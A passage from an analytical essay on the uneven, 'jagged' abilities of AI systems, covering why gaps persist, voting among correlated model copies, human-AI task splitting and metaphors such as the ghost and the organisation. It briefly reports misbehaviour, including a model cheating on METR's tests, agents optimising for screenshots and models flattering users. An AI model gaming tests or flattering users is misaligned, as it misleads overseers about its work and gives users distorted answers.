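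This is good evidence of what a skilled user runs into now, but weak evidence of how common each gap is. Mollick chose the projects, judged most of the results, and didn't give the same projects to human teams. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but couldn't afford to repeat it. Mollick's definition of AGI also leaves out dealing with other people and the physical world, where some of the largest gaps may be.

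One of his examples doesn't quite fit the claim that simple errors are over. He told Fable to preregister the research, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and methods before seeing the results. Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results had come in. It doesn't take refined taste to see that this isn't preregistration. Such failures may have become harder to notice simply because there is much more good work around them.

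If Mollick is broadly right, AI's weakest results on tasks with clear answers have improved a great deal, and the remaining unevenness is now in tasks that are hard to score. A jaggedness index built from ordinary benchmarks would then fall even if the gaps that matter most to users stayed the same.

### Why some gaps may last

Toner expects such gaps to persist partly because some work is hard to check. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works very well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can tell whether the answer is right. She contrasts these with planning a child's summer, where a parent has to choose among camps with different dates, reviews and prices while considering where the child's friends are going. It is hard to say exactly what should earn the reward for this planning, even though it isn't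 intellectually deep.

Experimental History's April 2026 essay *Infinite midwit* argues that a central gap in language models' abilities has not shrunk since 2022. It distinguishes objective intelligence, which solves problems with clear answers, from the subjective intelligence needed for questions such as how to live a good life. According to the essay, companies can train and check only the objective kind, so models have learned to count the r's in "strawberry" while the gap remains. Its example is their writing, which it describes as grammatically faultless but lifeless.

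Mollick's experience supports part of this. Polishing a world has no obvious score, so the agents invented one, and the teams started optimizing for the screenshots. But the essay overstates the difference between the two kinds of problem. People can say which of two poems they prefer, and a company can train on their answers, though this costs more than running a program and the judges may have bad taste. Fable's business plan impressed a professor of entrepreneurship, even though nobody can quickly check whether a business strategy is right. If subjective intelligence were impossible to test, it would also be hard to know that the hole had not shrunk.

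Another of Toner's reasons is that much of the information a job requires isn't written down. A programmer can paste code straight into a model. But a colleague of Toner's who manages research grants at Georgetown University works with several awkward computer systems and partly outdated guidance. The colleague also has to know whom to ask for an exception, and whether to email or call them. An AI that learned all this for Georgetown might have to start again at another university.

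A new employee would pick up such things over a few months. Today's models mostly can't learn this way, because their parameters normally stay fixed while people use them. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, lists this lack of continual learning as one of the handicaps of language models compared with brains. A model can keep notes instead, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much this can help. Faisal reports that one prize-winning method gives a model the complete history of what it saw and did and lets it search that history with code.

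But notes are a limited substitute for experience. Fable's agents wrote down every lesson they learned, and reading the resulting rulebook used up a large part of their working memory. An experienced employee doesn't need to review every past mistake before starting work, because they have absorbed most of the lessons and know which ones to ignore. Missing long-term learning is a good reason to expect gaps while models depend on notes, but not to expect them forever, since better software may bring models closer to learning as the employee does.

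Toner also points to settings where somebody is trying to make the AI fail. A company that puts a model on the open internet faces such an opponent, as does an army, but a scientist using one in the laboratory does not. An opponent will look for the system's weakest point, so its worst performance matters more than its average. Even a rare error becomes a serious gap if an attacker can produce it on demand. People fall for tricks too, but an attacker can usually test a trick on the same model many times before using it.

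Toner's last reason concerns physical work, which she warns is harder to separate from mental work than it seems. Her husband is a chemist who builds parts for his own experiments, finds out why they don't quite work, and builds others. An older scientist could advise him by video call, and by the usual definition that advice would be a purely cognitive task. Toner doubts that an AI without decades of tinkering would give equally good advice. Other research, such as mixing compounds automatically and measuring their properties, already suits robots quite well.

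Recent evidence on robots is mixed. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a November 2026 test in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100. All nine models earned full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, and Astra also successfully played a toy piano. But none got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes. The models could rarely grasp anything, and when they moved a box successfully, they squeezed it between the robot's palms.

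The scores were nevertheless rising fast. Claude Fable went from 29.1 points in version 5.1 to 57.5 in version 5.2. Some of the weakness also comes from outside the models. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, new control software raised Astra's success at standing up three bottles from 5 attempts out of 10 to all 10, and cut the typical time from 16.6 minutes to 4, with no change to the model. Neither test includes results for a person using the same controls, so we can't say how much of the gap is due to the models. Laundry is still one of the clearest examples of a task that is easy for people but not for models.

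For these reasons, some gaps are slower to close than others. But Toner thinks AI is probably improving in many of these areas. Morris and colleagues expect AI to remain jagged, though they admit that a sufficiently advanced system might remove its own weaknesses.

### Limited training effort

One might hope for a more general argument that training always produces uneven abilities. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to prove something like this. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, and each step improves some abilities more than others. Shu and Wei let $W_i$ stand for the total training effort that goes to ability $i$. The efforts add up to a fixed budget $B$:

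$$\sum_i W_i = B$$

If a company spends more of its budget on programming, it has less for other abilities. An ability that the training objective barely rewards will get little effort, however large the model is.

Shu and Wei then claim that when the efforts are spread unevenly, the gains must be uneven too. Their measure of jaggedness is the variance of the gains,

$$J_{\text{gain}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(G_i-\bar{G})^2$$

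where $m$ is the number of abilities, $G_i$ is how much ability $i$ improved and $\bar{G}$ is the average improvement. Apart from small errors, their theorem puts a lower limit on this variance that depends on how unequal the efforts were.

The proof doesn't establish that limit. It shows that each gain is at least some multiple of the effort, but the gains can still be equal. Suppose that training puts 1 unit of effort into reading clocks and later puts 2 units into programming, and that the early unit produces twice as much improvement as each later one. Both abilities then improve by 2, so the variance of the gains is zero despite the unequal effort. A weaker result in the paper does hold. If nearly all the effort goes to one ability and almost none to another, their gains will be unequal.

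Even that result is about gains, but whether the gaps are closing depends on levels. Suppose a model scores 90 in mathematics and 30 at reading clocks. A company then trains it mostly on clocks, and the scores rise by 5 and 50, to 95 and 80. The gains were very uneven, so $J_{\text{gain}}$ is large, but the gap between the two abilities has shrunk from 60 points to 15. Closing a gap requires this kind of uneven effort, and Shu and Wei suggest adding training objectives for neglected abilities.

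The paper also notes that effort spent on one ability can benefit another. The strong correlations across models suggest that this often happens, but they don't prove it, because newer models also get more training of every kind. The paper has no experiments measuring the size of these benefits. Its narrower claim, that making a model bigger won't by itself fix an ability that nothing in its training rewards, is still plausible. But that claim gives no reason to think such abilities must stay neglected, especially when companies can direct AI research at the models' own weaknesses.

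### Whether the training recipe is the cause

The objections so far mostly concern particular gaps, but Gwern, an independent writer, suggests that many gaps may share a cause in how people train neural networks such as language models. He asks why artificial networks are "smart in such stupid ways" while brains are stupid in smart ways.

Gwern is not convinced by two common answers, that brains have a better design and that people learn through their bodies. The many learning rules researchers have based on biology have done no better than the standard method for training networks, and the human brain looks much like an enlarged primate brain. As for bodies, he argues that training on robot data had not improved models at other tasks, whereas robots had benefited a great deal from models trained on text.

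His alternative starts from the size of the brain. GPT-3 had about 0.1 trillion parameters, while a very loose estimate for the brain is the equivalent of 100 trillion. Yet people learn from far less data than language models do. Gwern proposes that brains are enormously oversized networks that learn in very large steps (a high "learning rate") from a small and varied set of experiences. With small steps, a network may settle into the nearest solution that fits its data, including a patchwork of memorised cases. Very large steps could "catapult" it out of such solutions until it reached one that worked much more generally.

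Such a network would perform poorly for most of its training and remember few details. Gwern connects this to people forgetting their early childhood. He thinks a network trained this way would generalise far better than current ones and resist the altered images that fool image classifiers. He suggests testing this by training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps at high learning rates, then giving them arithmetic problems and deliberately difficult images.

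Gwern labels the proposal speculative and rates his confidence in it as "unlikely". Testing it would take a lot of compute because the effect is supposed to appear only in very large networks and late in training. Some of the evidence he cites has also changed since he first wrote the proposal in 2024. Models have closed several famous gaps without any known switch to his recipe, so the lack of it can't be the only thing that kept those gaps open. But if the newer models mainly learned each type of problem separately, as Ning's puzzles suggest, the deeper weakness Gwern wants to explain may remain.

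The proposal matters even if it is unlikely to work, because it would change what we should expect from the past record. Toner's reasons suggest that gaps will close one by one, with those in work that is hardest to check among the last. On Gwern's account, a new training method could close many of them at about the same time, including some that nobody had found. It might also weaken some of the strongest abilities, since a network that learned like a brain would memorise much less. Such a machine would have a more human pattern of strengths than any current language model, and the smarter-human picture would describe it better.

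## What speed, many copies and better thinking do for an uneven system

Developers can make an uneven system much more powerful without a new training method, by running it faster, running many copies of it, or giving it abilities that people don't have. These changes correspond to Bostrom's speed, collective and quality forms of superintelligence, and each affects the system's gaps differently.

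### A faster system with the same gaps

As an illustration, suppose that a job takes a person 100 hours. A machine can do 90 hours' worth of it 100 times faster, and the person still has to do the other 10. The job then goes

$$\frac{1}{\frac{0.9}{100}+0.1} \approx 9.2$$

times faster. It takes 10.9 hours, and the machine waits for the person during 10 of them. Making the machine faster still would save less than one more hour. If no person is available and the machine can't do the last tenth, more speed doesn't finish the job at all.

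Bostrom's speed superintelligence doesn't have this problem, because he defines it as able to do everything a human intellect can do. He allows minor exceptions, and would still use the term for a very fast system that couldn't dance a mazurka. But a system that can't tell whether its own experiments worked lacks an important ability, so it isn't a speed superintelligence however fast it runs.

Speed can make up for a missing insight if there is also a laborious route to the answer. Second Thoughts illustrates this with a well-known puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. The quick way to find how far the fly travels is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so it covers 15 miles. The slow way is to add up its trips of 12 miles, 2.4 miles, 0.48 miles and so on,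 which also total 15. The mathematician John von Neumann supposedly summed the series so fast that somebody assumed he had used the quick way.

A fast system still needs a method that works. Bhatia's puzzle-solving model would have lost on the nearly finished boards even at a thousand times the speed.

A lot of work also depends on steps that faster thinking can't speed up. Second Thoughts points out that a customer support agent can only talk as fast as the customer, and that AI researchers have to wait while a new model trains. Better thinking might reduce the number of training runs, because a better researcher learns more from each one.

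### Copies and votes

Copies are most useful when people can divide up the work, as Sumner did with the files of Bun. They can also reduce delays. Human teams often wait for the one person who understands some part of the project, but Second Thoughts notes that a team of AIs could copy that member. Copies have only the abilities of the original, though, so if it can't read a clock, a million copies can't either. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that human groups often think better than individuals because their members know different things and approach problems differently, and identical copies start without that advantage.

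Copies can still improve on one another's answers by voting, if their mistakes are independent. Suppose that three copies each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. All three are right 0.6³ = 21.6 per cent of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2 per cent of the time, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. For an odd number $M$ of voters who are each right with probability $p$, the chance is

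$$P = \sum_{k=(M+1)/2}^{M}\binom{M}{k}p^k(1-p)^{M-k}$$

If 101 voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, the probability $P$ that the majority is right is about 98 per cent. This is an example of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) explains, the theorem requires voters to be independent and better than chance. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

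Voting can therefore make an uneven system more uneven. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time on one kind of yes-or-no question and 40 per cent on another, its scores are 20 points apart. If 101 independent copies voted, the gap would be 96 points.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote can succeed even if most copies are wrong, as long as the wrong copies choose different answers. If most copies choose the same wrong answer, the vote will select it.

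### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the paper controlled for which company made them, which suggests that different companies' models may become more alike in their errors as they improve.

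Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. Writers of multiple-choice questions try to include a tempting wrong answer, which people who don't know the right one presumably choose too. Kim and colleagues compared models with random guessing, so their figures don't show that models share errors more than people do.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what shared errors do to a vote. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. If $k$ voters' errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, they carry about as much information as

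$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent voters. The correlation in the main test was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes.

The panel of nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time. Kohli estimates that it would have reached about 94 per cent if the models had voted independently. The best single model scored 71.8 per cent, and on two similar tests the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

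Adding voters doesn't help much when errors are this similar. However large the panel, $n_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* gives a formula for the accuracy of such a vote:

$$P \approx \Phi\left(\frac{p-\frac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers this only as an approximation, and it is rough when $n_{\text{eff}}$ is small. For 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, with Kohli's correlation, it gives about 63 per cent instead of 98.

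Kohli also estimates that panels of people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same items. That comparison favours people, who can hardly all be wrong together when the human majority decides which answers are right. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and many of the items are ambiguous enough that a "wrong" answer may be reasonable. But voting also helped little in *SLMJury* (2026), where small models judged whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-model juries beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

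Developers can make the copies' errors somewhat more independent by giving each copy different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to identify members of the public in recordings of city council meetings, and ran it in three ways, varying the examples or the stretches of recording it received. The runs were right 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among them was right 87.7 per cent of the time. Three independent voters with those scores would have reached about 94 per cent, so the vote achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

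Letting the copies talk may reduce their independence further. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents answered a question and then debated it. The debate barely improved on their first vote. Depending on the model, the debaters were also unanimously wrong 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than agents who reconsidered their answers separately, so anyone who trusted their agreement would have been misled more often.

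Models differ more on some tasks. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reports that six models tended not to make the same mistakes when they looked for errors. According to the paper, perfect cooperation between two models would have cut their errors by 18 to 77 per cent. This assumes that whenever either model is right, the pair accepts that model's answer, but actual pairs have to work out which answer to accept.

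### One success out of many attempts

This problem disappears when anyone can recognise a right answer cheaply. *On Jaggedness* (2026), an essay about AI's uneven abilities, notes that a system's best performance matters most when one success is enough, as with a correct proof or a material that has the desired properties. Suppose that each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

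$$1-0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

A majority vote among the same attempts would almost certainly fail, but a system that is nearly always wrong can still be very useful in a field where answers are easy to check.

The calculation assumes that every problem gives the system a 5 per cent chance. If the system instead solves one problem in twenty every time and never solves the others, its average is also 5 per cent, but 100 attempts at each problem will solve no more than one attempt did. Real systems seem to be somewhere in between. GPT-5, for example, always failed at about a third of METR's tasks close to its time horizon but succeeded at least sometimes on the others. If it had an independent 50 per cent chance on each task, ten attempts would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time. If the third that it always failed are truly beyond it, no number of attempts will get it past two thirds. (Some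 of those tasks may have a small chance of success that a few runs would not reveal.)

The quality of the check also matters more as the number of attempts grows. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of being right, 100 attempts produce, on average, 5 right answers and 95 wrong ones. A check that passes every right answer and one in ten wrong answers would pass all 5 right answers and between 9 and 10 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the answers that passed would be wrong.

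Using another model as the checker doesn't necessarily solve this, because it may make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models. This gave credit for wrong answers that matched the marking model's own, and so overrated models weaker than it.

The benefit of asking many models can depend heavily on who checks their answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The paper concludes that the models collectively know the answers and that voting fails to extract them. This is too generous, because at least one of 15 answers will usually be right by luck. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7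 per cent of the time. A checker who could pick out the right answer would have to supply most of the knowledge.

In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), small groups of agents debated each question, and the majority was right 74.3 per cent of the time. At least one agent gave the right answer 84.3 per cent of the time.

The same arithmetic makes heavy use risky when a single mistake can be disastrous. If each use carries an independent 1 per cent chance of such a mistake, the chance of at least one in 100 uses is about 63 per cent. Running more copies of an uneven system therefore helps a chemist looking for one good compound, but it may harm patients in a hospital, where a single wrong dose can be fatal.

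### Adding a faculty

A faster system or a larger group uses abilities its members already have, while Bostrom's quality superintelligence has new ones. His example of people who can't recognise a tune but are otherwise normal suggests that some talents need specialised brain circuits as well as general intelligence. Similarly, turning the patterns of light on our retinas into a room full of solid objects takes an enormous amount of computation, but it feels effortless because part of the brain specialises in it. Geometry homework feels harder because we have to do it with general-purpose thinking.

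Bostrom suggests that a machine could have specialised support of this kind for engineering, programming or business strategy. An engineer has to calculate where a bridge is weak, whereas such a machine might see it as easily as we see that a chair is missing a leg.

Bostrom writes that without the circuits for complex language, humans might have been just another primate, and that we would become superintelligent if we gained one new faculty of comparable value. A person with amusia who gained that faculty would still be unable to recognise a tune. The quality form of superintelligence fits uneven systems best because a mind can gain one ability without gaining or repairing another.

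However, Bostrom's comparison with elephants and chimpanzees suggests that a quality superintelligence would be better than us at most kinds of thinking. A single new faculty could make it so only if that faculty were useful in many fields, as language is. A machine with an unmatched ability to judge chess positions has something like a new faculty, but nobody would call it superintelligent for that reason.

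It can also be hard to tell whether a system has a new kind of ability or is just very fast. Claude Mythos Preview found ten thousand software vulnerabilities, which might be because it understands code in a way no programmer does, or because it applied ordinary skill to more code than programmers have time to read. A better test would be problems that large groups of experts can't solve even with plenty of time. Bostrom expects the parts of these problems to depend on each other so heavily that people can't solve or check them separately.

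### Whether a system can supply what it lacks

Bostrom thinks the differences between the three forms matter less in the long run, because each form could develop the technology to create the others. He says they have equal "indirect reach", even though they are directly good at different things. This claim is weaker than it may sound, because he puts present-day humanity in the same class, assuming we can eventually build some kind of superintelligence. Two systems can therefore have equal indirect reach even if one needs a week to develop the technology and the other a century.

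The claim is most plausible for speed superintelligence, which by definition has the abilities of human researchers. If they could build the other forms in a thousand years, it could presumably do so much sooner, although it would still have to wait for experiments. An uneven system may lack some of those abilities. To build the other forms, it has to identify what it lacks, find a way to gain it, and check that the result works. If it can't do one of these, being superhuman at everything else may not be enough.

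A model that can't count letters can make up for it by writing a program that counts them. Tools work well for weaknesses like this, where the task is exact and easy to recognise. The model doesn't have to discover the weakness itself, because a developer can tell it to run a program whenever somebody asks about spelling. But a developer would have had no reason to write an instruction for the car-wash question before it became famous, because it looks like a simple choice between walking and driving.

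Other models can make up for a system's weakness only if they don't share it. The six systems that Prunty and colleagues tested all had trouble keeping track of hidden objects, so combining them would probably do little to improve that ability. When one model has the missing ability, something still has to send it the right tasks.

People are the most obvious partners for an uneven system, since they are good at many of the things it finds hard. *On Jaggedness* describes this with a simple model in which a job succeeds only if every task in it succeeds. If the person's chance of success at task $i$ is $q_i^H$ and the AI's is $q_i^{AI}$, giving each task to whichever is better makes the chance of finishing the whole job

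$$\prod_i \max(q_i^H, q_i^{AI})$$

The table gives an invented example, in per cent.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 99 | 99 | 20 | 20 |
| Person alone | 80 | 80 | 95 | 61 |
| Better of the two on each task | 99 | 99 | 95 | 93 |

The AI is nearly useless alone because of one weak task, but extremely valuable with a person's help. Its unevenness does little harm as long as people can separate the tasks. *On Jaggedness* cautions that many jobs are too messy for this. For example, if one worker has to do both task 2 and task 3, the best option is to give both to the person, which succeeds 75 per cent of the time. The essay predicts that companies will reorganise jobs to make them easier to split, since today's jobs took shape before AI.

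Splitting the job also requires knowing which task the AI is weak at. If the AI recognised only half the time that task 3 should go to the person, and otherwise did it alone, the job would succeed 56 per cent of the time, which is worse than the person would do without the AI. *On Jaggedness* therefore argues that an AI that can predict when to use AI would be very valuable.

Current systems may not be able to do this reliably. On its own, Claude Fable found none of the problems with Mollick's literature course. Skilled people aren't always better judges, as the consultants showed when they trusted GPT-4 with the strategy task.

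People can catch the machine's mistakes by checking all its work, but this takes away much of the speedup. In the 100-hour job, the machine needed 0.9 hours for its share and the person needed 10 for theirs. Suppose nobody knows where the machine's gaps are, so the person has to check all its work, which takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand. That adds 9 hours, bringing the total to 19.9, and the job is only about five times faster than without the machine. If the machine could reliably flag exactly which parts needed checking, and there were few of them, the same team would work nearly twice as fast, even if the machine were no better at anything else.

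## Which other pictures fit an uneven system better

Anyone who works with an uneven system has to guess where it will fail before testing it there. The smarter-human picture leads to bad guesses because it implies that the system is most likely to fail at whatever people find hardest. Writers on AI have suggested other pictures, including the savant, the ghost, the alien, the organisation and the actor. A better picture would help us predict the system's strengths and gaps, and would allow for the system to improve, since many famous gaps have closed. Every comparison also creates some false expectation, so we need to know what it is and how much harm it does.

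### The savant

Schneider calls today's language models savant systems, after savant syndrome. Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain that people with the syndrome have a cognitive or developmental disability and at least one skill far above average. Kim Peek, who inspired the film *Rain Man*, is a famous case.

The comparison makes it easy to imagine extreme ability and inability in the same system, but it doesn't help predict where either will appear. Schneider writes that language models invent facts, agree with users too readily, repeat the biases in their training data and sometimes behave erratically, as when an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up a reporter's marriage. Thinking about Kim Peek would not lead anyone to expect these particular weaknesses. She attributes the flattery to training. Users tend to prefer answers that match what they already think, so a model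 that learns from their feedback learns to agree with them.

"Savant" also suggests a few fixed talents, such as music or naming the weekday of any date, in an otherwise limited mind. A language model's strengths include programming, law, medicine and much else, and its successor may have different weaknesses. Someone who took the word literally would underestimate how broad language models' abilities are and how fast they change. Schneider doesn't make this mistake, since she thinks a savant system could become superintelligent.

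Another reason to avoid the savant picture is that it relies on a doubtful account of people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people find the concept deeply problematic, because others have long stereotyped them as "idiot savants". Savant abilities may be more common among autistic people than in the general population, but people often exaggerate the connection. Many highly intelligent autistic people have no significant cognitive deficit, and not every savant is autistic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Joseph Straus, who would treat savant abilities as part of normal human variation.

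### The ghost

In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) wrote that today's AI research is about "summoning ghosts" rather than building animals. He was responding to Richard Sutton, a researcher who wants machines to learn from experience as animals do and thinks that if we understood a squirrel, we'd be almost done.

Karpathy objects that animals don't start from scratch. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It wouldn't get far by twitching its muscles at random and seeing what worked, so evolution must have built in most of the skill. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they first train a model to imitate a huge number of internet documents, and then train it on tasks. Karpathy calls the first step "our crappy evolution". He calls the result a ghost because it is an imperfect replica of people, distilled from what they have written.

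The useful part of this picture is the contrast between the pressures that shaped animals and those that shape language models. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy describes animals as bodies that have to stay alive in a dangerous world. Natural selection gave them fear, anger and a drive for status. Social animals also devote a lot of their brains to working out what others think and whom to trust, and curiosity and play help them explore.

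Most of a language model's training signal comes from imitating human text, so we would expect it to be strong where people have written a lot and weak where they have written little or where someone departs from usual practice. Karpathy ran into this when he wrote nanochat, a small and unusual program for training language models. In a passage quoted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025), he says that coding agents were very good at standard code but kept misunderstanding his because they remembered too many typical ways of writing it.

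Developers then reward the model for solving tasks. Karpathy says this gives it an urge to guess what a task is testing in order to collect the reward. One would expect such a model to be especially good at work that a computer can mark, and sometimes to try to score well without doing the job. Both have happened, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tests is an example of the second.

The last pressure is user approval. Companies test versions of a model on large numbers of people and favour the versions that keep users coming back. Karpathy predicts that this will lead models to flatter users. It also seems likely to leave them weak at telling people what they don't want to hear.

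Karpathy thinks these pressures make a model's abilities more uneven than an animal's, because an animal that fails at one vital task may die, while a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" does not. A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose an animal faces ten dangers and has to survive them all. If $s_i$ is its chance of surviving danger $i$, and the dangers are independent, its chance of living is

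$$\prod_{i=1}^{10} s_i$$

Suppose two animals each face ten dangers. The first survives each danger 95 per cent of the time, so its chance of surviving all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The second always survives nine of them but survives the tenth only half the time, so its chance is 50 per cent. Both average 95 per cent across the ten dangers. Natural selection favours the first animal, whose abilities are more even, but a training procedure that rewards the average would reward both equally.

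Karpathy overstates the contrast when he says that for animals, failing at any task means death. Evolution only selects for ability at tasks that an animal's ancestors faced, which is why people are bad at abstract logic and fall for optical illusions. Animals may be fairly even within their own way of life and very uneven outside it.

The ghost picture gives the most specific predictions of the five, and Karpathy has since tried to sharpen them. In a talk from April 2026, Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, attributes the peaks to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". His example is chess. Models improved a lot at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and some people took this as general progress, but he says that a large amount of chess data had gone into the training. An AI-written summary that he posted with the talk turns the idea into a rough formula:

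$$\text{peak} \approx \text{verifiability} \times \text{training attention} \times \text{data coverage} \times \text{economic value}$$

The formula shouldn't be taken literally. Chess skill is worth very little to an AI company, so multiplying by economic value would predict a small peak in chess. Economic value presumably matters mostly because it attracts training attention, which the formula already includes. Karpathy's shorter version is more convincing.

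The ghost picture allows for improvement, since a company can always decide to care about something new. Karpathy complains that models write bloated code and can't simplify a program as far as he wants, but he sees nothing fundamental in the way of fixing this. He thinks that people can make almost everything verifiable to some extent, even writing, for instance by using a panel of AI judges. (Such judges may share the model's blind spots.)

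That flexibility is also a weakness. One can always say that companies cared about the gaps that closed and didn't care about the ones that stayed open. A real prediction requires knowing in advance what a company trained its model on, and companies rarely say. Karpathy admits that a new model comes with no manual and that users have to explore it. When his interviewer asked what the framing changes in practice, he said he didn't know whether it had "direct practical power".

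He is also unsure how long it will last. In his interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he suggests that models rely too much on what they remember, and that researchers should look for ways to remove some of that knowledge while keeping the ability to solve problems. Such a model would lose some of its recall, one of its strongest abilities, but perhaps cope better with the unfamiliar. Karpathy thinks ghosts may become more like animals over time, or may always differ from them, as planes do from birds.

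The word "ghost" adds little here. It suggests a dead person's mind that has stayed behind with unfinished business, but the predictions come from the training pressures and would be the same under any other name.

### The alien

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's term "strange intelligence" is a careful version of the common idea that a language model is an alien mind, or at least as foreign to us as an octopus. The idea is a useful warning against projecting our own minds onto a machine, and it applies to more than ability. For example, we tend to assume that a highly intelligent being can also feel, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a strange intelligence may have one capacity without the other. They also think that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily we will miss what it is doing.

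But an alien mind could have almost any pattern of abilities. Someone who thinks of a model as an octopus will expect surprises but won't know whether they will come in reading clocks or in writing contracts. The picture allows for improvement in the model only because it includes so little about what the model is like now.

The octopus comparison also fits language models rather badly. An octopus's abilities and goals evolved without human help. A language model got most of its abilities from human writing, and it can explain a joke, draft a lease or comfort someone whose dog has died. Karpathy calls language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but adds that the contact is muddled because the models are still rooted in things people made.

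Picturing AI as an alien can lead people to ignore good evidence. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, models made more errors on problems that people thought were harder, so our sense of difficulty is some guide to where a language model will fail, though an unreliable one. It would presumably be much less useful for predicting a real alien's errors.

### The organisation

K. Eric Drexler objected to the smarter-human picture before chatbots were famous. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a Future of Humanity Institute report, he observed that studies of superintelligence usually imagined AI as a rational agent pursuing a goal, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. In an earlier talk with the same title, Drexler (2018) argued that people once had to extrapolate from human thinking because there was hardly any AI to study, but that they no longer had to.

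His alternative is to look at how people produce AI systems, what those systems do and what they make possible. Broadly, they provide services, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. If there were a service for every task, including developing new services, the collection would be as capable as a general intelligence without being one mind. Some of the services might be agents, but they would be products like the rest, and nobody would need to put one in charge.

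This picture makes unevenness unsurprising, since each service, like a department in a firm, does only its own kind of work. We would expect the system to do well where developers have built a good service, and badly where nobody has built one or where work passes from one service to another. Developers would improve it by adding services or connecting them better. Mollick's world-building project fits this picture well, since the agents' rules for approving one another's work slowed it down, as such rules might in a badly run firm.

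Drexler has since looked back at his report in an article also called *Reframing Superintelligence*. He thinks its abstract model fits today's reality quite well, even though language models "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". The divergence matters for the comparison with a firm, because a firm's departments employ different people with different training, while many of the "departments" in an AI system are copies of one language model with different instructions and may well share its mistakes. Picturing an AI system as an organisation can therefore lead people to expect more independent checking than there is.

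In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on his later articles, Drexler puts his view more strongly: "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity." He argues that people can steer superintelligence-level abilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. Even if people can build such workflows, companies may also build other systems, and part of a workflow may fail to do its assigned job, as the model that cheated on METR's tests did.

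Schneider accepts a similar picture but is far more worried by it. In an interview with Eric Markowitz for Big Think, she predicts that superintelligence will emerge from savant-like systems linking together into "megasystems", whose members might influence one another in ways nobody anticipates. Unlike Drexler's organisation, which somebody designed, hers grows by itself. The organisation picture helps us see how uneven parts can add up to something powerful, but we can't use it to predict which of these two kinds we will get.

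### The actor

Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has argued that we should describe what a chatbot does as role play. The underlying model can continue a text in almost anyone's voice, and the helpful assistant is one of the characters it plays. We can ask what the assistant believes or wants, just as we can ask what Hamlet wants, without assuming that the model believes or wants the same things.

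Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop a version of this idea at Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model*. A model first learns to simulate many kinds of characters from the text it reads, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A chatbot user is talking to something roughly like a character in a story the model is writing. Another page on *The persona selection model* adds that the model only simulates what such a character would probably do, so it doesn't "puppet" the Assistant for purposes of its own.

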